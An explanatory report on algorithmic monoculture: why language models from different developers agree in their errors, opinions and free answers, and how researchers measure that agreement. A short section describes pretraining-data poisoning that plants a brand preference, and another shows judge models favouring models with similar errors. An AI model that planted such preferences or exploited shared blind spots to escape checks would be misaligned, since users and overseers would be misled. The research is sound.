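# Correlated preferences and algorithmic monoculture across language models from different developers

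## What monoculture means and how a language model acquires preferences

A large language model is a program that learns from a large collection of text to predict which words come next. Its developer, the company or group that builds and releases it, then trains it further to answer questions and carry out requests. People now consult these models for facts, advice, opinions and help with purchases. Models from different developers often give the same answer, even when many different answers would be acceptable. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 750 responses, 80.5% compared time to a river.

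Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same model, or on models whose outputs correlate strongly, so that their outcomes are not independent. The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where a region that plants a single crop can lose the whole harvest to one pathogen. Someone who is refused a loan at one bank can normally try another, but if both banks score applicants with the same model, the second application is unlikely to succeed.

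### A better tool that leaves its users worse off

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can lower the quality of decisions even under normal conditions, whereas the comparison with crops suggests that it does harm only when something unexpected happens. In the paper's model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Every candidate has a true value, which is the same for both firms and which neither can see. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or with a common algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

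The model can be worked through by hand with three candidates, worth 200, 100 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. In this example, rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard description of noisy rankings that divides a ranking's probability by a fixed factor for each pair of candidates in the wrong order. If that factor is 2 for the firms' own evaluators and 2.2 for the algorithm, an evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm 60%. The table shows the expected value of a firm's hire, averaged over which firm chooses first.

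| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 124.1 | 122.7 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 128.2 | 123.9 |

A firm that adopts the algorithm gets 128.2 instead of 124.1 if its rival doesn't use it, and 123.9 instead of 122.7 if its rival does. Both firms therefore adopt it and get 123.9 each, less than the 124.1 each would have had if the algorithm had never existed. Kleinberg and Raghavan liken this to Braess' paradox, in which a new road makes every driver's journey longer.

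Their general theorem rests on two conditions. One is that when two independent rankings disagree about who comes first, the top candidate on either list is better, on average, than the second candidate on that list. A firm that hires second from a shared list gets the second candidate, while an independent ranking might have given it a different top candidate. The other is that a firm does better when its rival ranks less accurately, because a less accurate rival leaves more good candidates behind.

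The proof then gradually raises the algorithm's accuracy and considers a firm whose rival uses the algorithm. When the algorithm is only as accurate as the evaluators, the firm does better with its own evaluator. When the algorithm is nearly perfect, the firm does better using it too. At some accuracy in between, the two choices are equally good. By the second condition, the firm's own evaluator is worth less against a rival using the algorithm than against a rival using an evaluator, so at this accuracy both firms do worse sharing the algorithm than they would if both used their own evaluators. At slightly higher accuracy, this is still true, but each firm now strictly prefers the algorithm.

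The losses in the published examples are small. With three firms and four candidates, Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated that each firm's utility was about 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it; in another case the total loss was about 4%. Some ways of modelling the noise remove the effect, and with one kind of noise and 15 candidates, a firm gains by sharing its rival's list. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved that firms acting selfishly still achieve at least half of the best possible total, for any number of firms and sources of advice. The proof assumes that no candidate has negative value and, roughly, that every source is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. Systematically biased advice breaks the second assumption. The guarantee then weakens as the bias grows, and disappears if the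 bias has no limit.

### Shared parts and the people they affect

Competing companies rarely run the same program, but they more often build similar systems from the same parts. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, therefore widened the definition of monoculture to cover similar systems. They also proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, that systems will more often fail the same people if they share training data or an underlying model. To measure this, they divide the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. For example, if two systems each fail 10% of applicants independently, both would be expected to fail 1%. If both actually fail 4%, the score is 4.

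The results supported the hypothesis more clearly for shared data than for shared models. On credit and census records, systems trained on the same sample generally scored higher on shared failures than systems trained on separate samples of the same population. On the credit records, error rates were nearly identical in the two set-ups, so accuracy would not have revealed the difference. Sharing an underlying model gave mixed results. In tests on photographs, systems trained from scratch on the small task dataset failed the same people more often than systems built on a common, broadly trained model.

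Models trained on the same data can fail on the same people. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) consider a small group of qualified people who are absent from the training sample. If the group is one person in a thousand and the sample holds a thousand people, the chance that the sample contains no member of the group is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. Every model trained on that sample then lacks evidence about the group, and all of them may reject its members. Three firms with separate samples of the same size would all miss the group only about 5% of the time.

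A shared score does not necessarily hurt applicants overall. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg (2023) modelled a large job market in which applicants also have preferences among firms. When all firms use one score, an applicant who qualifies at one firm qualifies at all of them and can take the job she likes best. When firms score independently, she may qualify at some firms and not others, so more people settle for a lower choice. The number of openings is the same in both cases, so a shared score changes who is left out but not how many. Firms do worse with a shared score. Under independent scoring, an applicant needs only one high score among many, and as long as extreme scoring errors are rare enough, the best of many scores separates strong applicants from weak ones almost perfectly. Some strong applicants also do worse with a shared score, because a single unlucky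 score shuts them out of every firm. Peng and Garg leave aside the case in which the shared score is biased against a group, which is the case closest to a leaning that many language models have in common.

### Which agreement counts

Language models can agree in their errors, opinions or recommendations, and evidence of one kind of agreement is not evidence of the others. Researchers can identify errors by checking answers against a key. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on one set of exam questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. Opinions have no answer key, so researchers can only compare them with those of people or other models. A recommendation may be sound for the person who receives it but still move a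 market towards a few sellers when millions receive the same one.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes repetition within one model, where the model gives much the same response each time, from homogeneity between models, where different models give similar responses. Two models could each repeat themselves every time and never agree with each other. Only agreement between models matters to a user who asks a second chatbot to check the first.

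Whether agreement is a fault depends on the question. A model that varied its answer to "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" would be worse, because there is only one right answer, but "What is a good Mother's day gift?" has many. Both questions come from a classification of tasks in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025), which argues that researchers should judge sameness by the kind of task. Accuracy alone also produces much agreement. If two independent models are each right 90% of the time, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). For this reason, Kim and colleagues concentrate on questions that both models get wrong.

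A claim that models agree *too much* therefore needs a null model, a statistical description of how much they would agree if they were independent. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that the amount of excess agreement depends heavily on which null model is used. A null model that allows for some questions being harder than others already predicts that models will get the same ones wrong, which leaves much less agreement to explain.

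### From web pages to an assistant

In this report, a language model has a preference if it gives one answer a higher probability than the alternatives. The term does not imply that the model wants or likes anything. These probabilities form over several stages of training, which most companies do not disclose. One exception is Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the data for every stage and the intermediate versions of the model.

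Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. For Olmo 3, it used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text, and training adjusts its weights, the numbers inside the model, to make the actual next token more probable. Olmo 3 then went through a shorter midtraining stage of 100 billion tokens, with more mathematics, code and question-answering, followed by a stage on long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave as an assistant. It can already favor some answers over others. If web pages tend to follow "the best running shoe is" with one brand, that brand becomes a likely continuation.

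Much pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, put its share at 97% of the documents available for Olmo 3's pretraining collection and at 100% for DCLM and FineWeb, two other open collections. Closed developers do not publish comparable figures, so outsiders can only infer how much their data overlaps.

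The next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the base model on example requests paired with answers. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) describes the model as learning to follow instructions and structure its answers at this stage. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then uses pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as better, and trains the model to make that answer more probable relative to the other. Olmo 3's training ends with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes those that earn a reward more likely, such as correct solutions to mathematical problems.

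Another language model, called a judge model, often decides which answer in a pair is better. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) gives the details for two open models. For Tulu 3, OpenAI's GPT-4o rated answers from a pool of 22 models, and the top-rated answer became the one to imitate. For Olmo 3, a language model judged half of the pairs. In the other half, an answer from Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B was automatically treated as better than one from a much smaller model. In both cases, another developer's model helped determine what the new model would favour.

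Distillation is a more direct form of the same dependence. A developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs or token probabilities of another, the teacher. The purpose is usually to give the student the teacher's abilities cheaply, but the student can also pick up other traits reflected in the outputs, such as preferences.

Retrieval differs from all of these because it happens when the user asks a question. The system looks up web pages and uses their text to answer. Two chatbots that retrieve the same page may give the same answer, and that answer may change when the page does, whereas an answer stored in the weights stays until the developer retrains or replaces the model. A model with a search tool may not use it. When Parikh put 42 brand questions to Claude Opus 5.5 with web search available, it answered all of them from memory.

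### Three routes to the same answer, and a planted preference

Models from separate developers can thus come to agree by three routes:

- **Common data.** Developers pretrain on overlapping text, above all from Common Crawl.
- **Common training methods.** Developers use similar example answers, similar preference training and judge models that favour similar things.
- **Copying between models.** Developers train on one another's outputs, through distillation or because text written by models has found its way into the web pages they collect.

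These routes can overlap. For example, using a competitor's model as a judge is part of a training method, but it can also copy that model's preferences into the new one. Jiang and colleagues list shared data pipelines and contamination with model-written text as possible causes of the similarity they measured, but say the exact cause is unclear because training records are not public.

All three can operate without anyone intending a particular result. A planted preference, by contrast, is a leaning towards a brand, person or view that someone deliberately introduced through the training data. Graf and colleagues studied the effect in small models of their own. They mixed small amounts of text favouring one of two rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus, into ordinary pretraining data. They then tested whether the model gave a higher probability to a sentence praising the favoured company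 than to the same sentence with the names swapped. A planted preference shows in everyday answers, without the secret phrase needed to trigger a backdoor, the better-known kind of tampering. It looks just like a leaning that the model picked up from the web in the normal way.

Widespread agreement among models does not show that an outsider can choose which answers they share. To bias most models through common training data, planted text would have to enter several developers' collections, pass their filters, shift the base models noticeably and survive SFT and DPO. If the bias spreads by copying, the text might need to do this in only one model, provided that other developers train on that model's outputs and the bias survives the transfer.

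## Exam questions: how often models give the same wrong answer

Most of the evidence on how often language models agree comes from multiple-choice exams. Leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on standard tests, often publish every answer too, so researchers can compare hundreds of models without running any of them.

Kim and colleagues took answers from two leaderboards. The first, run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The second, Stanford University's HELM, had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options each. The questions cover subjects such as history, law and computer science. For every pair of models, the researchers took the questions that both got wrong and calculated how often the two chose the same option.

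The average on HELM was the 60% mentioned earlier, compared with a third for random picking. On Hugging Face it was 42%, compared with 12.7%. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than they would have by picking at random.

On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, both failed about 22% of the questions, or roughly 3,100, and gave different wrong answers to only about four of them. A match this close suggests a common origin or a mistake in the leaderboard's records, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

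The researchers also had 20 models rate how well each of 60 résumés fitted each of 30 job descriptions, 1,800 pairs in all. They rated 450 of these pairs by hand and subtracted their own rating from each model's. For typical models from different companies, the differences correlated at 0.65. Part of this correlation comes from the subtraction, because if a human rating is too low, both models will appear to have rated the pair too high.

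### Company, architecture and accuracy

A regression estimated how much each feature of a pair of models adds to the rate at which they agree when both are wrong. The last row of the table combines three of the published coefficients.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Typical pair from different companies | 0.398 | 0.602 |
| Added if both come from one company | 0.066 | 0.022 |
| Added if both have the same base architecture | 0.076 | no data |
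| Added if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 0.050 | 0.136 |

On HELM, accuracy matters far more than company for how often two models give the same wrong answer. When both are wrong, two models well above average in accuracy would choose the same option about 74% of the time, even if they came from different companies. On Hugging Face, company and architecture each matter slightly more than accuracy. Kim and colleagues conclude that seemingly different models may be making more similar errors as they improve.

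Accurate models may err alike for less worrying reasons. Kim and colleagues point out that some wrong options are closer to the truth than others, and better models may prefer these. On a four-option question, a model that can rule out two absurd options has only one wrong option left to choose.

Mistakes in the answer key would have a similar effect, because two models that both give the correct answer would both be marked wrong. Suppose the key is wrong for 20 questions in a test of 1,000, and the models answer all 20 correctly. Those questions make up 5% of the apparent errors of a model marked wrong on 400 questions, but 20% for a model marked wrong on 100. More accurate models would therefore seem to share more of their errors, even if they shared no real errors.

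### Effects on marking and hiring

Researchers often use a judge model's own answers to mark those of other models. Kim and colleagues found that this inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the judge's own company, and made the scores of more accurate models too low.

For example, suppose a judge model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and a second model answers 60 correctly. Both are right on 55 questions and both are wrong on 15. The judge marks an answer correct whenever it matches the judge's own. If the two models choose the same wrong option on a third of the 15 questions, the second model scores 55 + 5 = 60, which equals its true score. If they do so on 60% of the 15, as the average pair of models did on HELM, it scores 55 + 9 = 64.

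The researchers also used the résumé ratings to simulate hiring. Firms used randomly chosen models to rank the same applicants for the same job, and each interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% (0.75 to the power of 20) would have got none.

The 20% figure measures how much the firms' shortlists overlap, but it doesn't show that anyone was wrongly rejected. If all 20 firms ranked the applicants perfectly, they would all interview the same quarter and reject the other 75%. The résumés also came from three different fields, so many applicants were a poor match for any particular job.

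In another simulation, each firm could hire only one person, and applicants had their own preferences among firms. When all firms used the same model, the applicants the researchers rated highest were less likely to find a job than when firms used different models. The firms did best when each used one of the AI companies' latest models. These models' errors are more correlated than those of randomly chosen models, but their greater accuracy outweighed this.

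When all firms shared a model, successful applicants got jobs they liked better, as the theory of matching markets predicts. Applying widely also mattered less. Applicants who applied to 30 firms were about twice as likely to find a job as those who applied to one, but seven times as likely when firms ranked applicants at random.

### A measure that corrects for accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that uses all the questions, including those that models get right. They call it chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

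CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 0 means two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 is the maximum.

A language model gives every option a probability. For a question with options A, B, C and D, the observed agreement is p₁(A)p₂(A) + p₁(B)p₂(B) + p₁(C)p₂(C) + p₁(D)p₂(D), where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities. This is the chance that both would give the same answer if each drew one at random according to its probabilities. Goel and colleagues average it over all questions. The expected agreement is

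expected agreement = m₁m₂ + (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) × the average of 1/(k − 1)

where m₁ and m₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and k is the number of options. The first part is the chance that both are right. The second is the chance that both are wrong and pick the same wrong option, if all wrong options are equally attractive.

Many developers do not release probabilities, so researchers can instead give the chosen option a probability of 1, which makes m₁ and m₂ the models' ordinary accuracies. For two models that are each 80% accurate on four-option questions, the expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.653. If they actually give the same answer 76% of the time, their CAPA is (0.76 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.31.

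An older measure, error consistency, makes a similar correction but is based only on whether each answer is right or wrong. Unlike CAPA, it would rate two models that are always wrong in different ways as perfectly similar.

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and this trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

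They also found that judge models favour models that make similar errors to their own. Nine judges marked written answers from other models without an answer key. One of them, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama had beaten the smaller Qwen model by 51% to 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions. For every judge, similarity to the marked model still correlated with the score it gave, at between 0.35 and 0.65, after the researchers controlled for the marked model's accuracy. A second model from another company is therefore a weaker check on the first than it seems if the two make similar errors.

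### Hard questions create agreement too

Jo and colleagues point out that neither CAPA nor the comparison with random picking accounts for some questions being harder than others. For example, two independent models might each be 95% accurate on easy questions and 45% accurate on hard ones, in a test with equal numbers of both.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
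| Accuracy of each model | 95% | 45% | 70% |
| How often both are right or both are wrong | 90.5% | 50.5% | 70.5% |
| What their accuracy alone predicts | 90.5% | 50.5% | 58% |

The two models agree exactly as often as their accuracy predicts within the easy questions and within the hard ones. Across the full test, they agree 12.5 percentage points more often than their overall accuracy predicts, and their results correlate at 0.30, even though the models share nothing but the questions.

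To allow for difficulty, Jo and colleagues used item response theory, a method that psychologists developed to analyse exams. It estimates the chance that model j answers question i correctly as

P(correct) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the question is, and aᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. It turns 0 into 50%, 1 into 84% and 2 into 98%. If aᵢ is 1, a model of ability 1 has a 98% chance of correctly answering a question with dᵢ = 1, and a 50% chance with dᵢ = −1.

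The researchers fitted these numbers to the leaderboard data. They then subtracted each estimated probability from the actual result, counting 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model had an estimated 95% chance of answering correctly, the remainder is 0.05 when it was right and −0.95 when it was wrong. Two models' residual correlation is the correlation between their remainders. It would be zero in the example above.

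On both leaderboards, the residual correlations were much smaller than those from the earlier measures. Some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. When Jo and colleagues fitted the same kind of model without letting difficulty vary, the high correlations returned, so accounting for difficulty had reduced them.

Goel and colleagues judged that question difficulty was not a significant confounder, because models were only slightly more similar on harder questions. But they were checking the rise in similarity as models improve, and their check doesn't show how much of the overall agreement comes from mixing easy and hard questions. In the example above, mixing them creates excess agreement even though neither half of the test has any.

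*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026), a less thoroughly documented study, reports a similar drop. The median CAPA was 0.50, and the median residual correlation after a comparable adjustment was −0.02. In a smaller test of ten models on new questions, a small positive dependence of 0.07 remained between model families.

### What the adjustment can hide

The difficulty of a question is estimated from the same models' answers, so a question counts as hard if most of the models fail it. If they all fail it because they learned the same mistake, the method will still attribute the failure to difficulty.

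Jo and colleagues showed this in a second experiment. When they analysed only OpenAI's models on HELM, the residual correlations looked like noise, although these models probably share much of their design and training data. Correlations among the OpenAI models appeared as the researchers added models from other developers. A test on census data gave the same result. The researchers trained 40 random forests, programs that each combine many decision trees, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The forests seemed independent until the researchers added other types of program to the analysis.

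In a uniform group, the models fail mostly the same questions, so the method rates most questions as very easy or very hard. When different models correctly answer some of the "hard" questions, those ratings no longer fit, and the original group's shared failures become visible.

Jo and colleagues also proved that, for any pattern of right and wrong answers, there is a null model under which the models are independent. They sorted the questions by which models answer them correctly. With two models there are four types of question: both right, both wrong, only the first right, and only the second right. Within each type, each model's result is fixed, so one model's result adds no information about the other's. A null model this flexible fits any data, so it can't detect monoculture. On real data, the residual correlations also shrank towards zero as the researchers allowed for more separate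 kinds of ability.

Someone therefore has to decide which causes of agreement to treat as normal, and the data cannot settle this alone. Two readings of the HELM results remain possible:

- The models may be close to independent, and agree mainly because the same questions are hard for all of them.
- The models may have strongly correlated errors that the analysis cannot separate from difficulty, because HELM includes too few models that are different enough.

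Jo and colleagues say they cannot tell which is correct. The Hugging Face data are clearer. When the researchers allowed for two kinds of ability, the models fell into two clusters. These roughly followed developer and model family, rather than overall accuracy or skill in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues conclude that at least some monoculture exists among those models.

The second reading matters most for a planted preference. If the same false statement had entered every developer's training data, questions about it would look hard, and adjusting for difficulty would remove the agreement that the statement had caused.

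### Tempting options and favourite letters

Some wrong options attract far more models than others, so random picking is a poor baseline. Suppose 70% of the wrong answers to a question go to one option, 20% to another and 10% to the third. Two independent models drawing from these shares would match 54% of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²). This is close to the 60% that Kim and colleagues measured on HELM, and well above the third expected from random picking.

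Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, built a baseline for how often two models would give the same wrong answer, using the wrong answers that other models gave to each question. Comparing two models with this baseline shows whether they agree more than is usual for their group, but not whether the whole group shares a mistake, because a shared mistake would raise the baseline too.

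Some pairs of models still shared more wrong answers than others, and the similarity of their text partly predicted which pairs did. Tieman and Markou collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts, such as chat requests. They measured similarity by how much better a file-compression program worked on two models' responses together than separately, because text with similar patterns compresses well together. Pairs with less similar responses shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests, even among models of similar accuracy whose responses had similar meanings. The correlation between difference in text and shared wrong answers was modest, averaging −0.22, but it appeared on all ten tests. Groups of five models chosen for their differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other groups of similar ability. So some of the agreement seems to reflect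 how particular models produce text, as well as how hard or tempting the questions are.

The exam format can also create agreement. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for patterns in the errors of 24 models beyond their overall skill. The largest was a preference for certain answer letters, which stayed with the letters when Ali reordered the options. The pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and only a small excess remained without that model.

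### Forecasts and estimates

Studies of forecasts and numerical estimates avoid the problem of answer letters but have other difficulties. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events with known outcomes from Metaculus, a forecasting website. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The correlations between the errors of the three pairs of models were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made little difference.

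These figures are less striking than they sound, because all forecasters err in the same direction on any given question. If an event happens, every forecast below 100% is too low, and if it doesn't, every forecast above 0% is too high. If two people who know nothing wrote down unrelated numbers around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and half of the events happened, their errors would correlate at 0.86 (0.25 divided by 0.29). Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, but the comparison is only fair if both figures use the same definition of error.

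All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

Spiro then looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' biases by comparing the Metaculus users' combined forecasts before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, on 179 questions that were open at the time. The forecasts had moved towards what the language models later predicted, with a correlation of 0.20. But they had also moved towards the true outcomes, and once Spiro allowed for this, no clear influence from the models remained. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Metaculus users are also experienced forecasters who were much more accurate than any of the three models, so they had little reason to copy the models.

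The study also compared biases across five subject areas. Before ChatGPT, people and language models overestimated events in much the same areas, with a correlation of 0.87. Afterwards, the correlation was −0.28. Spiro suggests that the models learned their biases from human writing, which would explain the earlier resemblance. Five areas are too few to be confident about this, and the change was not statistically significant.

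Better evidence of shared errors comes from *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), in which 15 small models made rough estimates of quantities. Their average errors on each question correlated at 0.83 across pairs of models, or at 0.64 to 0.67 by methods less sensitive to extreme quantities. The correlation was still 0.60 to 0.69 after removing the trend with size, which matters because a general tendency to underestimate large numbers and overestimate small ones would also make errors correlate. The models tended to miss the same quantities in the same direction. Difficulty alone explains this less well, because a hard question should produce some guesses that are too high and others that are too low. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than other pairs.

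### Newer models

Models released in 2025 and 2026 still fail on many of the same questions. Song, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, tested GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each from a different developer, on tasks taken from research projects. In chemistry and physics, the accuracy of every pair of models correlated above 0.8 across types of task. This could be because some types of task are harder for any model. Difficulty explains less well why all four made the same mistake on 4 of 22 questions about producing metal–organic frameworks, a class of porous materials, though four questions are not many. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five chatbots on 500 calculation problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash's right and wrong answers correlated with those of most other chatbots at only about 0.38 to 0.54, which was lower than typical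 among the five.

Using models from different developers reduces the overlap only slightly. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mix of easier tests, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.46 between families. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. These correlations don't account for question difficulty, which alone produced a correlation of 0.30 in the two-model example above.

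In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models acted as judges and chose the better of two answers. The errors of leading models from different companies correlated at 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Gemini. The correlation between a leading model and an openly available one was only 0.07. Shared difficulty does not easily explain this gap, because cases that were hard for every judge should also make the errors of these mixed pairs correlate more. The leading models may have learned similar mistakes from similar training, or they may share good judgement on cases where the answer key is wrong. The experiment doesn't identify the cause. Either way, six judges with the leading models' average correlation of 0.44 provide about as much information as two independent ones (6 / (1 + 5 × 0.44) = 1.9).

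Lower correlation does not always mean fewer shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

share of false claims that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose that two models each accept 20% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of them, and with a correlation of 0.26, both accept 8.2%. If the second model in the less correlated pair is slightly less accurate and accepts 25% of false claims, both accept 9.5%, and most of the benefit of the lower correlation disappears.

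Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in 15 openly available models. They used probes, simple programs that read a true-or-false verdict from a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The probes' errors correlated at least as strongly as the errors in the models' written answers, so the wording of those answers doesn't fully explain the agreement.

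Chen gave 67 models from 21 providers a set of mathematics problems, and all of them failed the same 17 of the 330 problems that every model attempted (5.2%). The correlations between pairs of models predicted that all of them would fail only about 2%. Mistakes in the answer key or the automatic marking could account for some of these cases. No system that picks its answer from those 67 models could get the rest right, whether by taking a vote or by choosing one model for each question.

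## Open-ended questions: how often models give the same free answer

Exam questions have fixed options, which makes it easy to see when two models agree, but many requests to chatbots have no such options. Jiang and colleagues sorted about 35,000 real requests to GPT-4 and classed 26,070 of them as open-ended, meaning several different answers would be equally valid. To measure agreement on such requests, researchers must first decide when two differently worded answers count as the same, and their results depend heavily on how they decide.

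### Measuring similarity with embeddings

Jiang and colleagues drew the requests from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, and named the open-ended ones Infinity-Chat. Typical examples are requests for a joke about electric vehicles or a tip for managing a team. GPT-4o sorted the requests. To check its sorting, the researchers had three people judge each of 100 requests, and the majority judged 89 of them to be open-ended.

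They then gave 100 requests to more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25. Each model answered each request 50 times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, to 1, so that each model drew tokens according to its own probabilities. A model that assigned a reasonable probability to several answers should therefore have produced several of them.

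To compare the answers, the researchers used an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers. The list describes a direction in a space with many dimensions, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar directions. For two lists x and y, the usual measure is

cosine similarity = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + …) / (length of x × length of y)

where the length of x is √(x₁² + x₂² + …). For example, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, so their similarity is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96. Two lists that point in the same direction score 1, and two at right angles score 0.

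When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity of its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. The average was 0.81 between DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Both models used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe some phone cases.

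Rewording a request had little effect on how similar the answers were. In a test with 42 models, the average similarity was 0.82 for answers to the same wording and 0.78 for answers to paraphrases of it.

For each request, Jiang and colleagues also picked out the 50 most similar answers from the 1,250 that the 25 models gave. These came from about eight models on average. If every model had its own distinctive answers, all 50 would come from one model, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that 50 answers picked at random would come from about 22. The result therefore lies between complete separation and complete mixing. Nobody has worked out what number to expect if 25 independent writers answered the same request.

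### One favourite metaphor

In the best-known result, Jiang and colleagues plotted the 25 models' metaphors for time in two dimensions and saw a large group about rivers and a smaller one about weaving. In one version of their paper, they wrote that the answers "form just two primary clusters", and in another they described two visually prominent regions of the plot.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this description on their own 750 answers from 15 mostly newer models, and on 2,150 answers from 43 models that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. Two-dimensional plots of the embeddings kept only about a third of the variation in the new answers and less than a fifth in the shared ones. The researchers then ran clustering algorithms on fuller versions of the embeddings and found more than two groups at almost every setting.

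They then had Claude Fable 5 read the answers and label what each one compared time to, without using embeddings.

| Time compared to | 15 models tested by Schaeffer and colleagues | 43 models tested by Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| A sculptor | 18.4% | 1.3% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| A weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.3% |

An answer with several metaphors counts once for each. One comparison dominates and many others are rare. Weaving is not even the second most common.

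Much of the variety in the 15 models' answers came from five models that sometimes offered a list of metaphors for the user to choose from. Of the 37 metaphors in the 750 answers, 26 appeared only in these lists. The agreement looks stronger when only the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor are counted, since 85% of them chose the river.

Answers about time are also unusually similar compared with those about other topics. Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors about twelve topics and had Claude Fable 5 identify the main idea in a sample of the answers. The most common idea accounted for 72% of answers about change and 68% of those about time, but only 24% of those about food and 23% of those about nature.

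### Different ideas that score as similar

The larger dispute is over the baseline. A similarity of 0.8 is well above the 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. However, any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic, some vocabulary and often a length, so two people's answers would also be more alike than a blurb for a new religion and a paragraph about oxygen. Jiang and colleagues note that the low figure only shows the scale of the measure and is not a matched baseline.

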